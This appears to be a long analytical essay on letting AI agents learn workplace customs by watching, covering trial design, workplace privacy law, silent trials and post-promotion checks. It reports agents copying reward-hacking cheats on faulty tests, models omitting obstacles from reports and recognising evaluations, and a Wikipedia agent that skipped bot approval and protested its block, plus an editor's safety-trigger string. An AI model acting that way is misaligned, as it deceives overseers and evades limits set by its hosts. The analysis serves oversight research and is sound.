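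The third group would show whether an agent can learn as much from a recording of another agent's mistakes as from making them itself. The agent that watches the recording starts with the same evidence as the agent that made the mistakes. If it then does as well as that agent does from turn 101, agents can learn from mistakes regardless of who makes them, and an operator could record one newcomer's errors in an office and show them to every later agent there. If it does worse, the models need to be sanctioned themselves, and watching will be a poor substitute until that changes.

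A fair comparison would require two changes to NormGym. The memory should record everyone's sanctions the same way it records the newcomer's. The trial should also vary how often residents break the norm, from never to often, because NormGym, unlike an office, guarantees that a watcher will see some breaches. Testing observation periods of 25, 50 and 200 turns would show how soon the benefit levels off.

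The trial would need more runs than Li and colleagues made. Each of their models learned each norm only once and relied on the same guess in all three café tests. Detecting a rise in the success rate from 45 to 55 per cent takes about 390 independent learning runs in each group, by the usual standards (a 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of finding a real difference). Eight runs on each of the fifty norms would provide 400.

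The answer would also depend on how much is lost by delaying. NormGym gives an agent 20 points for a complete errand and deducts 20 for a breach and a tenth of a point per turn. Suppose a newcomer could complete three errands in the 100 turns it spends watching. It would give up 60 points and avoid 10 in deductions, so watching would have to prevent at least three breaches to be worthwhile. An office that can estimate its own values for these quantities could use them instead.

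Even a clear result in a simulated café might not hold in an accounts office. NormGym and the debates each have a single norm that never changes and an immediate sanction for every breach. An office is harder because an agent would be learning dozens of customs at the same time, and Ruth might show her annoyance through a week of curt replies. But an office is also easier because the agent can ask questions and a well-read model could guess the purpose of many customs, and nobody knows which of these differences matter more.

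An operator with fifty offices could test this by having the agent watch for a month before starting work in 25 of them, chosen at random, and start at once in the other 25. A clerk would approve its payments in both groups. With so few offices, the trial could detect only a large effect, such as a fall from 70 to 30 per cent in the share of offices where the agent breaks an important custom in its first month of work. At the end of that month, someone would have to visit each office and ask the staff, including whoever does Ruth's job there, what the agent had got wrong. Counting complaints wouldn't be enough, because many people react to a breach by going quiet.

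## What else an agent takes in by watching: misconduct and private information

An agent that learns an office's customs by watching also sees the staff cut corners. Suppose the wholesaler's payment software requires a second signature above £500, and the clerks avoid this by paying a £900 invoice as two payments of £450. Both payments go through and nobody objects. An agent that reads the payment log has as much reason to copy this as to take Calder invoices to Ruth.

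Splitting invoices may even be a norm. If the clerks grumble at a colleague who holds up a payment to get the signature, that is a sanction, and an agent with good normative competence will learn to split invoices to avoid it. Weaker models also copy harmless habits, which waste only a little effort, but splitting invoices removes a check that might catch a fraud.

### Copying an accepted cheat

Agents pick up misconduct from one another, at least in programming. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments on reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The experiments used 20,111 agents on six commercial models. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which expected a wrong answer, so a correct program always failed it. The instructions forbade code written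 to suit particular tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task as specified. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code or reporting the fault, or cheat by writing code that gave the wrong answer the test expected.

Many agents could also open a record of their teammates' submissions. An automatic check labelled each one "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. These results come from several of the experiments, all with the model GPT-5.6 Luna:

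| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from teammates | 7% |
| Only honest work | 4% |
| An accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, and a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| An accepted cheat, and a teammate's warning | 82% |
| A cheat with no label, and the same warning | 20% |

Rejecting a cheat did little to stop agents from copying it. Most agents copied a cheat that the automatic check had labelled as rejected. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw the cheat went on to cheat too.

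Vaid suggests two explanations. The first is that agents may take acceptance as permission. When lone agents read a sentence saying that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty record and no such sentence. The second is that the record shows agents how to cheat, which would explain why they copied rejected cheats. A payment log could provide both permission and a method, because it shows that the payments went through and how the clerks split an invoice.

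This makes recordings of breaches riskier to use. They can be valuable evidence of a norm, but a recording of a clerk splitting an invoice also shows the agent how to do it, even if a reprimand follows. An office that keeps such recordings should probably tell the agent which rule the clerk broke before showing them, since the warnings in Vaid's experiments worked much better when nobody had accepted the cheat.

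The agents also carried cheating over to new work. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, with no teammates' work in view, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had first seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the gap nearly disappeared (39 against 32 per cent). An office might therefore reduce this carry-over by having one agent watch and list the customs, and another do the work from that list. Someone would still have to check the list for misconduct, such as splitting invoices above £500.

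### Spread through a network

An operator with fifty offices might let its agents learn from each other's records. Vaid tested something similar in 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on a problem over several rounds and saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted honest agents submitted correct code. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. After three rounds, 30 per cent of agents were cheating when the honest agents stayed silent, and 12 per cent when they posted warnings. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

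A shared library can spread cheating even when nobody has planted a cheat. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents working on mathematical proofs. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a common library, so agents looking there for good techniques found fraudulent proofs.

Misconduct may spread less easily among agents that aren't already looking for a way to cheat. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a case in which OpenAI agents used exploits that other agents had suggested on a message board. The paper notes that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already exploring how to cheat, so the board may mainly have justified what its readers were doing anyway.

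### From copying agents to copying people

Vaid's figures don't show how often agents that watch clerks would pick up misconduct. All the tasks were programming problems in which honest work failed a test, whereas a clerk who wants a second signature can usually get one honestly in ten minutes. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments, and about 80 per cent of the agents ran on the same model.

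No people took part in these experiments, either. The closest substitute was a set of cheats written by the experimenters, which agents copied in 11 of 84 cases, compared with 48 of 84 for cheats written by agents. The two sets may have differed in other ways, but this is some reason to expect that agents will copy clerks less readily than they copy each other. But every agent had an explicit rule against cheating. An accounts agent may have no rule against splitting invoices, and would then have less reason to hold back.

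Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that the group had accepted, so at least one current model can reject a practice it has seen a group accept. Operators shouldn't assume this holds everywhere. Vaid cites another experiment, by Hu and colleagues, in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

### When to refuse a local norm

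Watching for longer won't help an agent recognise misconduct that the whole office accepts. If every clerk splits invoices, each new case is more evidence that splitting them is the custom. The agent needs a standard from outside the office's conduct. The obvious sources are the law, the operator's rules, and principles the model learned in training.

The law covers the worst cases, such as bribes and forged invoices, but it rarely settles who must approve a £900 payment. The operator's rules can settle that, but some written rules are obsolete, and an agent that treats every departure from the handbook as misconduct will insist on rules the office dropped years ago. The model's own principles could cover what the law and the rules leave out. Suppose the clerks pay small suppliers last because those suppliers complain least, and this is legal where they work. The agent might reasonably think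 it unfair. But people disagree about such cases, and an operator that relied on the model's principles in fifty offices would be imposing one model's opinion on all of them.

There is also a good argument against giving the agent much freedom to refuse. The agent watches to learn customs that look arbitrary from outside, and arbitrary customs can look corrupt. In the payment log, one supplier's invoices go through Ruth, an employee the handbook doesn't mention, for no stated reason. An agent trained to look for fraud might well suspect her of taking a cut.

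False alarms would be common even if the agent were fairly good at detecting misconduct. Suppose that 2 of an office's 100 unusual customs are misconduct, and that the agent objects to 90 per cent of misconduct and 10 per cent of harmless customs. It will then object to about 12 customs, of which about 10 are harmless. If it ignored every custom it objected to, it would break about 10 legitimate norms that it had spent weeks learning.

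A better rule is to treat customs differently based on whether they add or remove a safeguard. Taking Calder invoices to Ruth adds a check, so the agent can adopt the custom from observation alone and lose only a day if it is pointless. Splitting invoices removes a check, so the agent should leave those invoices to a clerk until someone with authority over the rule has explicitly waived it. When asked, the office manager may say that the £500 limit is obsolete, or she may not have known about the practice. Asking the nearest clerk isn't enough, since he may be the one who splits the invoices.

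This rule misses some cases. A custom of sending only foreign-owned suppliers' invoices for a second check adds a safeguard but is probably discriminatory. Keeping certain emails from the auditor is also a problem, though it may look like ordinary discretion. In such cases, the agent has to rely on the law and its own principles. If it has doubts, it should decline to do its part and ask about the custom, which does less harm than accusing Ruth of fraud.

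Even a question can cause trouble, because if the clerks find out that the agent's questions reach the manager, they will be careful about what they do and write in front of it. The agent will then learn less about the office's legitimate customs as well as any misconduct.

### Recording people at work

The clerks have reasons to be careful even if they do nothing wrong, because an agent that watches an office also records information about the people in it. Two years of office mail will contain invoices, someone's request for medical leave, and perhaps a complaint about a colleague.

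The best-known case is Meta's Model Capability Initiative, a programme that began recording US employees' computer use in April 2026. Workers cited in WIRED's *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak* said the tool captured keystrokes, mouse movements and screen content. Meta told Fortune (2026) that agents meant to help with everyday computer tasks needed real examples of people doing them. Employees could not opt out at first. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that more than 1,800 later signed a petition against the programme. Some feared that it would capture their passwords and immigration documents.

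In June, Meta let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption, according to an internal memo described in Toohey's *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (2026). Later that month, an engineer found that anyone in the company could open the collected data. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* reports that 45,000 database tables were exposed, including private conversations and performance data. Quartz (2026) reports that, according to one employee, there were also tax and medical records. Meta suspended the programme and said it had no indication that staff had improperly accessed any of the data. In September it was still suspended, and Meta indicated that taking part would be optional if it returned.

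Other companies have looked for similar material. Fortune mentions a January report that OpenAI was asking contractors to upload real documents from previous jobs, with instructions to remove anything confidential. A contractor who agrees to share her own work can't consent for her old employer or the clients mentioned in the documents. *Indian Workers Are Resisting Efforts to Train Their AI Robot Replacements* (Yadav, 2026) describes how factory workers in India have resisted head cameras that record their work to train robots.

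Some Meta employees worried about privacy and also feared that the recordings would help build systems that could replace them. Ruth might not mind an agent reading her invoices but still object to teaching it what she checks, and stricter security wouldn't resolve that objection.

### Consent and the law

Weber and Taneja want the lawful basis for recording and the rights of the people recorded to be settled before an agent's observe-only stage begins. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires an employer to have such a basis. Consent is usually a weak basis, because an employee can't easily refuse her boss. An employer will more often claim a legitimate interest, and must then show that the recording is necessary and that the employees' interests don't outweigh its own. If a morning of interviews would reveal the same customs, months of screen recording will be hard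 to defend as necessary.

The employer must also tell people what it collects and why, and collect no more than that purpose requires. It will often need to assess the risks in writing before it starts systematically monitoring staff. Information about health or trade union membership gets extra protection. The employer also owes these duties to outsiders, such as a supplier's sales assistant who mentions her illness in an email about a late delivery.

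In some countries, staff also have a collective say through a *works council*, which employees elect to represent them to management. In Germany, if employees have elected a council, the employer needs its agreement before introducing technology that can monitor their conduct or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. A log that shows an agent which clerk handled each invoice would also let a manager count each clerk's mistakes, so the employer would very likely need the council's agreement even if nobody planned to use the log that way.

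US employees generally have weaker protection. New York, for example, requires private employers to notify new staff in writing of electronic monitoring, but does not require them to get a works council's agreement.

Confidentiality is a separate duty. The wholesaler may have promised Calder to keep its prices secret, and the outside firm that operates the agent may also work for Calder's competitors. Weber and Taneja's design keeps each organisation's records apart, which is a sensible minimum. An office should also check where its recording software sends data. In *As workplace surveillance grows* (2026), Bussewitz reports on a university investigation of common workplace monitoring programs. Some had passed workers' names, email addresses and other details to hundreds of outside companies without clearly disclosing it.

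### Collecting less

Meta recorded keystrokes to teach its models how people use menus and keyboard shortcuts. An agent learning an office's norms doesn't need keystrokes. To learn about Ruth, it needs to know who handled each invoice, in what order, and whether anyone objected. The payment log and the invoice mailbox already hold much of this information.

The office can replace names with stable labels, such as "clerk D". The agent can still tell one person's habit from a custom that everybody follows, and somebody can tell it when the observation period ends that clerk D is Ruth. In an office of six people, though, anyone who works there could guess who clerk D is. Such records also remain personal data under European law.

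Recording only volunteers also works, but more slowly. Suppose three of five clerks agree and each handles an equal share of the Calder invoices. The agent sees 1.2 of these a month instead of two, so it needs ten weeks instead of six to see the three that would make it fairly sure of the custom. If one volunteer explains what she is doing as she works, a single invoice may be enough. The office would still have to keep colleagues who appear on her screen out of the recording if they haven't agreed to be recorded.

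The agent loses more information when the office leaves out private messages. People often object to a breach privately, so an agent that can't read their messages may see the direct payment to Calder but not Ruth's complaint. The office should still leave out private messages and have the agent ask about what it can't explain.

The office can delete the recordings once colleagues have checked the agent's list of customs. The agent needs to keep only each rule, its date and the number of cases supporting it. If the developer has already trained a model on the recordings, removing one person's information from that model is much harder than deleting the recordings. An office that only wants an agent to learn its customs has little reason to allow that training.

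## Whether good conduct during a trial predicts good conduct afterwards

An office that deletes its recordings of the staff will still want to keep its record of what the agent decided in each case and whether anyone had to correct it. The office manager needs this record to decide whether the agent may pay suppliers on its own, but a clean record is usually weaker evidence of good conduct after the trial than she might expect.

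### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the agent gets a share p of its drafts wrong. The chance that n independent drafts contain no errors is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about

3/n.

After 300 drafts without an error, the 95 per cent upper bound on an agent's error rate is 1 per cent. An agent with a higher error rate would have less than a one in twenty chance of producing 300 clean drafts in a row. Ruling out an error rate of one in 10,000 by the same standard takes about 30,000 clean drafts, which is more than six years' work at 400 a month.

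An error rate of 1 per cent may be good enough for ordinary invoices. At 400 invoices a month, it means four wrong payments, which cost £80 in total if each costs £20 to sort out. But if a change to a supplier's bank details comes up only once in every thousand invoices, collecting 300 clean cases would take more than 62 years, so no realistic trial could show that the agent handles these changes safely.

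The drafts must also be independent for the bound to hold, and they often aren't. Anthropic commissioned a test in which an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, tried to hijack Claude Code with instructions hidden in material the agent read. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the newer Claude models in auto mode. If the attempts were independent, the bound would be 0.4 per cent. But the firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each. If every repeat of a scenario would have turned out the same way, the test covers only 72 independent cases, and the bound is about 4 per cent. Similarly, if 300 clean drafts came from 60 suppliers, and the agent's errors depend entirely on the supplier, the bound is 5 per cent rather than 1 per cent.

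An operator with fifty offices could collect 30,000 drafts in six weeks by combining their records. These would be good evidence about errors the agent would make anywhere, such as misreading a total, but poor evidence about local customs, because the operator can't tell from 49 offices without someone like Ruth how the agent will behave in the office where she works.

The manager should also count every draft since the trial began. If she restarts the count after each error and promotes the agent once it gets 300 right in a row, the agent will pass if the trial lasts long enough. An agent with a 1 per cent error rate has only a 5 per cent chance of getting its first 300 drafts right, but it will get 300 right in a row after about 1,900 drafts on average, or roughly five months.

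### When reviewers miss most of the errors

The bound assumes that somebody would have noticed each error. Suppose instead that 10 per cent of the agent's drafts are wrong and that the clerks catch 13.6 per cent of those, the rate at which Anthropic's paid testers refused dangerous commands. Out of 400 drafts, 40 are wrong and the clerks correct five or six. The measured correction rate is

0.10 × 0.136 = 1.4 per cent,

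although the true error rate is seven times as high. With reviewers like these, an agent could get 36 per cent of its drafts wrong and still stay below a 5 per cent limit on corrections.

Weak review also makes a record with no corrections much less informative:

| Drafts without a correction | Time at 400 a month | Upper bound if reviewers catch every error | Upper bound if they catch 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
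| 100 | one week | 3% | 22% |
| 300 | three weeks | 1% | 7.3% |
| 3,000 | seven and a half months | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| 30,000 | over six years | 0.01% | 0.07% |

Clerks who check real payments may well catch a larger share of errors than paid testers do. If they catch half, the upper bound on the error rate after 300 drafts is 2 per cent. But checking more drafts cannot limit the estimated rate of errors that involve a custom none of the clerks knows.

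Tired reviewers can make an agent appear to improve. If clerks' attention fell over a month as the testers' did over a long session, they would go from catching 17 per cent of errors to catching 5 per cent. The correction rate for an agent that was wrong 10 per cent of the time throughout would then drop from 1.7 to 0.5 per cent. That would satisfy the condition in Weber and Taneja's scheme that the rate must fall before a promotion.

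Shadow mode avoids this problem because there is no draft for a clerk to approve without checking. But it compares the agent's work with the clerk's, and treats whatever the clerk did as correct.

### Silent trials in hospitals

Hospitals already run AI models in shadow mode on live patients' data. They usually call this a *silent trial*, though McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, also give the name "shadow trial". *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes one at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London that covered 1,052 admissions over six months. A model predicted on admission how long each heart patient would stay. The researchers stored the predictions where clinicians couldn't see them and later compared them with the actual lengths of stay.

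A silent trial can expose a failure that earlier tests missed. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that uses ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which kidneys have an obstruction that will need surgery. The model's *AUC* is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen obstructed kidney higher than a randomly chosen unobstructed one. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and a coin toss has an AUC of 0.5. On a random fifth of the original data, the model's AUC was 0.90. In a silent trial on 523 kidneys, its AUC was 0.50 and it classified every kidney as obstructed. Doctors never saw these predictions, so the errors led to no unnecessary treatment.

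The team suspected three causes: the new patients were younger, more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side, and the images looked different. Giving the model each child's age and which kidney was shown raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main problem was the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and when the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUC rose to 0.85. After retraining, the model scored 0.91 in a second silent trial on 711 kidneys. It still wrongly flagged 46 per cent of the unobstructed kidneys, partly because the team had chosen a cut-off that would miss few obstructed ones.

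An accounts agent could have the same kind of problem if the archive contains only typed invoices but the live mailbox also receives photographs of crumpled ones. A test on archived invoices would not reveal the problem, but a week in shadow mode probably would.

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, tested a system closer to an office agent, in which several language-model agents read doctors' notes to find side effects of cancer immunotherapy. They scored it by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a system finds most of the real cases and raises few false alarms. The system scored 0.92 for current side effects on 263 older notes. In a three-month silent trial on 884 new notes, it scored 0.72 for current side effects and 0.79 for past ones. The trial scores also covered judgements about the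 cause of each side effect, among other things, so they aren't strictly comparable with the earlier score. Gallifant and colleagues attribute the decline to changes in the mix of patients and in how doctors wrote their notes.

Moving a model to another hospital can cause a similar drop. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* lists a 2021 model by Lin and colleagues for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its AUC was 0.86 on data from the original source and 0.75 on patients from elsewhere, who had a different mix of conditions. Hundreds of US hospitals had adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, but when researchers tested it at a large academic hospital, its AUC was 0.63 and it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, according to *From Algorithm to Bedside*. Local adjustment can help. Another sepsis model, by Wardi and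 colleagues, had an AUC of about 0.82 at an outside hospital after its developers adapted it using that hospital's data.

El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, reviewed 18 studies of medical AI and found that good results in early tests often didn't last when researchers tried a model on new patients or in a new place. In one exception, Schinkel and colleagues (2023) monitored a model for deciding when to test patients' blood for infection and found that its performance stayed stable while conditions in the hospital changed.

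This is good evidence that an agent needs a trial in the place where it will work, because tests on old data often overstate its performance. It is weaker evidence on the office manager's main question, whether an agent that does well in a silent trial will do well in live use. Few hospitals have published that comparison. *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* looked at groups that had introduced models to predict when patients would get worse, and only two groups reported performance on the same measures before and after the introduction.

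### What a silent trial can't measure

A silent trial shows what a model would have recommended, but not what people would have done about it. *AI as an intervention* argues that researchers should judge medical AI by its effect on patients. That effect depends on the staff as well as the model. Staff may ignore a good warning because they get too many bad ones, or follow a bad one against their better judgement, a tendency known as *automation bias*.

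Gallifant and colleagues therefore ran a separate randomised study in which 17 research staff reviewed notes with and without the system's help. The help cut the typical time per note from about seven minutes to four, and staff were more likely to get a note completely right. They also agreed with each other far more about how severe the side effects were, but their severity grades did not clearly become more accurate. They may have agreed because they were all following the system, including when it was wrong. The silent trial couldn't have revealed this, because nobody in it saw the system's answers.

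People's reactions to the agent can also change the cases it handles later. During a silent trial at the wholesaler, clerks still open every invoice, and one of them might notice that a supplier has quietly changed its terms. Once the agent pays invoices alone, perhaps nobody will notice. A supplier might also learn that the agent pays any invoice that matches an order, and check its own bills less carefully. The agent would then be working under different conditions from those in which it earned its record.

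A useful agent can even appear to get worse after its trial. Suppose it flags 50 invoices as probable double bills and is right about 40. In a silent trial, nobody acts on the flags, all 40 double bills eventually come to light, and 80 per cent of the flags are recorded as correct. In live use, a clerk phones each supplier, and the suppliers withdraw 30 of the 40 bills before anyone records them as double. Only 10 of the 50 flags, or 20 per cent, are then recorded as correct. A developer who retrained the agent on that record would teach it to stop flagging double bills. El Arab and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, which found that monitoring can avoid such harmful retraining if it accounts for these effects.

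### Why a record expires

A record describes one model, doing one kind of work, in one set of circumstances. All of these can change after the trial.

Software companies update their models often, sometimes faster than anyone can publish a test. When Anthropic reported the hijacking test in August 2026, it noted in a footnote that its results for OpenAI's Codex could change because OpenAI had released a new version of the relevant feature the week before. An update can also make one habit worse while leaving most behaviour unchanged. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes a finding from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) that the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. An office that relied on the old model to mention a missing delivery note could find that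 the new one sometimes doesn't, even though its invoices are just as accurate.

New kinds of task can cause errors even when the model stays the same. Suppose the agent was promoted with an error rate of 1 per cent, and the wholesaler then starts to buy from abroad. If a tenth of its invoices are now in foreign currencies and the agent gets 30 per cent of those wrong, its overall error rate rises to 3.9 per cent. Nobody could have predicted this from the old record. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends using a silent trial to count how often a model is given patients of a kind it wasn't built for. An office could likewise list the kinds of invoice that the trial covered and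 send any other kind to a clerk.

The agent may also recognise that it is on trial. In the same findings quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. A model that knows it is being tested won't necessarily behave differently, but if it does, a longer trial won't show how it behaves the rest of the time. Suppose an agent makes improper payments in 0.1 per cent of cases when it thinks someone is checking and in 5 per cent when it thinks nobody is. If it recognises the trial, even 30,000 cases would only give the office a more precise estimate of the 0.1 per cent rate.

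An agent can recognise shadow mode fairly easily, because its payments never appear in the ledger. It might then take extra care because it expects a grade, or less care because it can tell that its actions have no effect. Claude models have broken into real systems while treating them as simulated, which is a reason to take the second possibility seriously.

### Limited live trials

Trials are still useful, but a silent trial shouldn't lead straight to full autonomy. A limited live trial can come between the two. The wholesaler could let the agent pay a random half of its invoices under £100 for three months while clerks pay the other half. Any difference between the halves in late payments, complaints or reversed payments would probably be due to the agent, including its effects on how the staff work. The £100 limit keeps each mistake small. The agent's actions also have real consequences,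 so it has less reason to think it is in a test.

In the review of models that predict when patients will get worse, silent evaluations lasted 4.4 months on average and small live trials lasted 10.1 months. Every group that reported a fall in hospital deaths had run a small live trial, and three-quarters had also run a silent evaluation. That doesn't prove that the trials saved lives, since a hospital with the staff to run a careful trial may also provide better care in other ways. But a longer live stage makes sense, because people need time to settle into new habits.

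A live trial of small invoices can't show how the agent handles large ones. Its results also depend partly on the agent being new. Clerks who know about the trial may watch the agent closely for three months and then stop.

### Checks after promotion

The office should therefore keep checking after the agent is promoted. If a clerk carefully checks a random 80 of 400 payments each month and finds no errors in four months, the upper bound on the agent's error rate falls just below 1 per cent. If the error rate then jumps to 5 per cent, she has a 98 per cent chance of finding at least one error in the first month. If she checked only one payment in fifty, the chance would be 34 per cent.

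She should decide what to do with each invoice before she looks at the agent's answer, so that she can't simply approve it. At five minutes an invoice, this takes less than seven hours a month, about half the time needed to review every draft. A hospital project in El Arab and colleagues' review used a similar method. Senior doctors gave the cases a second reading, and staff tracked patients who came back, to find what the software had missed. An office can likewise track suppliers who call about a wrong payment.

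Random checks also work well against an agent that recognises tests, provided that the clerk picks the payments after the agent has made them, because the agent then can't tell which ones she will check. If it makes ten improper payments in a month, the clerk has an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one. But she would miss a single improper payment four times out of five, so the office still needs a cap on large payments.

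When the checks find more errors, the office has to work out why before it reacts. Weber and Taneja distinguish three possible causes. If the agent has got worse, the office should restore the earlier version and review more of its work. If the people have changed how they do things, the agent needs to observe them again. If the standard of judgement has shifted, for example because a stricter clerk has taken over the checks, the office should revise the standard and apply it to the older results too.

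### A fresh trial after each update

An updated model needs a new trial record, but repeating the whole trial after every update may be impractical. Collecting 300 drafts takes three weeks, so if the software company updated its model every month, the agent would spend about three-quarters of its time on trial. An operator can ask the company to keep the old version available until the new one has passed.

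It can also have both versions handle the same 300 archived invoices. If they disagree on six, a clerk needs to check only those six, which takes less than an hour. The comparison shows what the update changed, but it doesn't reveal errors that both versions share. For example, if both versions pay Calder directly, it will show no difference.

The new version should then spend a short time drafting live payments for approval, because archived invoices may differ from the ones now arriving, as the kidney images did. It can produce a hundred drafts in a week. Even if all of them are correct, the error rate could still be 3 per cent, but the comparison with the old version gives the office some reason to expect a lower one. A week is probably enough for ordinary invoices, where a mistake costs £20. If the update also gives the agent new powers, such as phoning suppliers, the office should test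 those in a separate trial, because the old record is no evidence of how the agent will use them.

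## Whether watching first would have prevented known failures

Three incidents from early 2026 give a rough test of what an observation period can prevent. In each, the first rule the agent broke was already written down, so a few minutes of reading, a request for permission or a software block would have helped more than weeks of watching. Watching looks more useful for preventing what two of the agents did next, after people turned them away.

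### An unapproved bot on Wikipedia

In March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist created several Wikipedia articles on subjects such as AI safety. The account belonged to an agent that was built on Claude and ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act by itself for long periods. Bryan Jacobs, an executive at a financial software company, operated the agent. According to ForkLog's *AI Agent Protests Wikipedia Ban* (2026), he asked it to contribute to articles it found interesting, and stopped checking closely after it had edited a few.

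Volunteers recognised the writing as AI-generated and flagged it on 6 March. The agent admitted it was an AI, and an administrator, Ilyas Lebleu, blocked the account for running a bot without approval. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* dates the account's first edits to the first week of March. But in a passage quoted in Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026), the agent wrote that it had been editing "for weeks" before anyone flagged it. The Wikipedian's date seems more reliable, because its writer worked through the talk pages and the agent's blog left out other awkward facts. If the agent did edit for weeks, it spent a long time in the community without applying for approval.

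The articles broke two written rules. As Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, explains, the guideline then in force already prohibited using AI to write new articles from scratch. (Editors extended it to existing articles on 20 March, too late to apply to TomWikiAssist.) The other rule was the requirement for approval. Wikipedia's bot policy, as it stood in May 2024, describes the procedure:

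1. The operator files a public request stating exactly what the bot will do. Operators should be editors in good standing with experience of that kind of work.
2. Other editors comment and ask questions.
3. A member of the Bot Approvals Group, volunteers who supervise bots for the community, typically allows a short trial. The operator watches the bot, reviews its edits and repairs its mistakes. The group can extend the trial if problems appear.
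4. The group approves or declines the task. A completely new task usually needs a new request.

Any administrator may block a bot that skips these steps. The procedure is a form of staged permissions, granted by the host. For bots with administrators' powers, the policy suggests a "dry" run without those powers, which is close to shadow mode. An editor quoted in the policy compares approval to a driving licence, which a good driver needs as much as a bad one. By that standard, TomWikiAssist needed approval even though its edits cited sources.

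The group would probably have declined the request. Under the policy, unsupervised bots generally shouldn't make changes that depend on context, such as correcting spelling, and writing an article takes far more judgement than that. The procedure would therefore have prevented the harm by keeping the agent out, without teaching it anything.

The agent seems to have known about the approval process. Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia's AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026) reports that the agent later admitted to skipping the process because it was slow. According to IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles*, the agent called its decision to continue without approval a plausible interpretation of the rules. A month of observation won't do much to improve an agent that knows a rule and finds a way around it.

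Watching could even have misled the agent. Only bots need approval to edit, so an agent that watched human editors for a month would have seen thousands of people write and correct articles without asking anyone, and could easily have concluded that it was free to do the same. It could have learned of the requirement by watching only if it had thought to follow other bots' requests for approval.

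Three of the other approaches would have worked better. The agent could have asked people who know the answer by applying for approval. It could have acted within limits by working only in its own user pages, where the policy lets a bot work without approval if it doesn't disrupt anything, though editors could still have deleted an obviously AI-written draft there. Or Jacobs could have read the policy himself and blocked the agent from publishing until it had approval.

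### After the block

A blocked account can usually still write on its own talk page. A few days later, Lebleu asked on the agent's talk page what its purpose had been. The agent answered at length and named its operator. Another editor then posted a string of characters meant to trigger the safety features of Claude-based agents. This had silenced the agent once before, but this time it failed, and the agent posted a complaint about that editor's conduct. According to The Wikipedian, the agent cited Wikipedia's rules on civility, harassment and personal attacks, and asked uninvolved editors to file a formal complaint on its behalf. It then lost access to its talk page too.

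Knowledge of local customs might have helped here. The agent could cite three policies, but it apparently had little idea how volunteers would take a formal grievance from a bot they had just blocked. Earlier block discussions are public, and the agent might have learned from reading a few hundred of them which replies settle a dispute and which get an account shut out completely.

Yet some of this was in writing. The bot policy tells operators not to use a bot's account to answer messages about the bot, so Jacobs should have handled the whole discussion. The policy also makes the operator responsible for a bot's edits and for repairing any damage, and it requires the bot's user page to identify the operator's account. Editors therefore had good reason to ask whether Jacobs had told TomWikiAssist to edit, though the agent objected in *The Interrogation* (2026) that this was "not a policy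 question". The agent says one editor also asked for Jacobs's GitHub and LinkedIn accounts, which there was less reason to do because the policy requires only a Wikipedia account.

It's also unclear how much of the protest was the agent's idea. Gizmodo reports that Jacobs told an interviewer he "might have suggested" that the agent write about the experience. In *Tom's Blog*, tom-assistant describes a publishing workflow in which Jacobs reviews each post before it appears. If they followed it in March, he approved the protest. The Wikipedian adds that an editor found signs that the operator had changed the agent's code between the two attempts to silence it. An agent might well write a protest that its operator suggested, even if it knew Wikipedia's customs well.

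The blog also had a rule meant to prevent angry posts. In *Tom's Notes*, tom-assistant describes holding every draft for at least 24 to 48 hours. Malwarebytes reports that the agent waited and then published anyway. A delay helps only if the agent, or a person who reads the draft, learns something in the meantime.

### Rejected code and a personal attack

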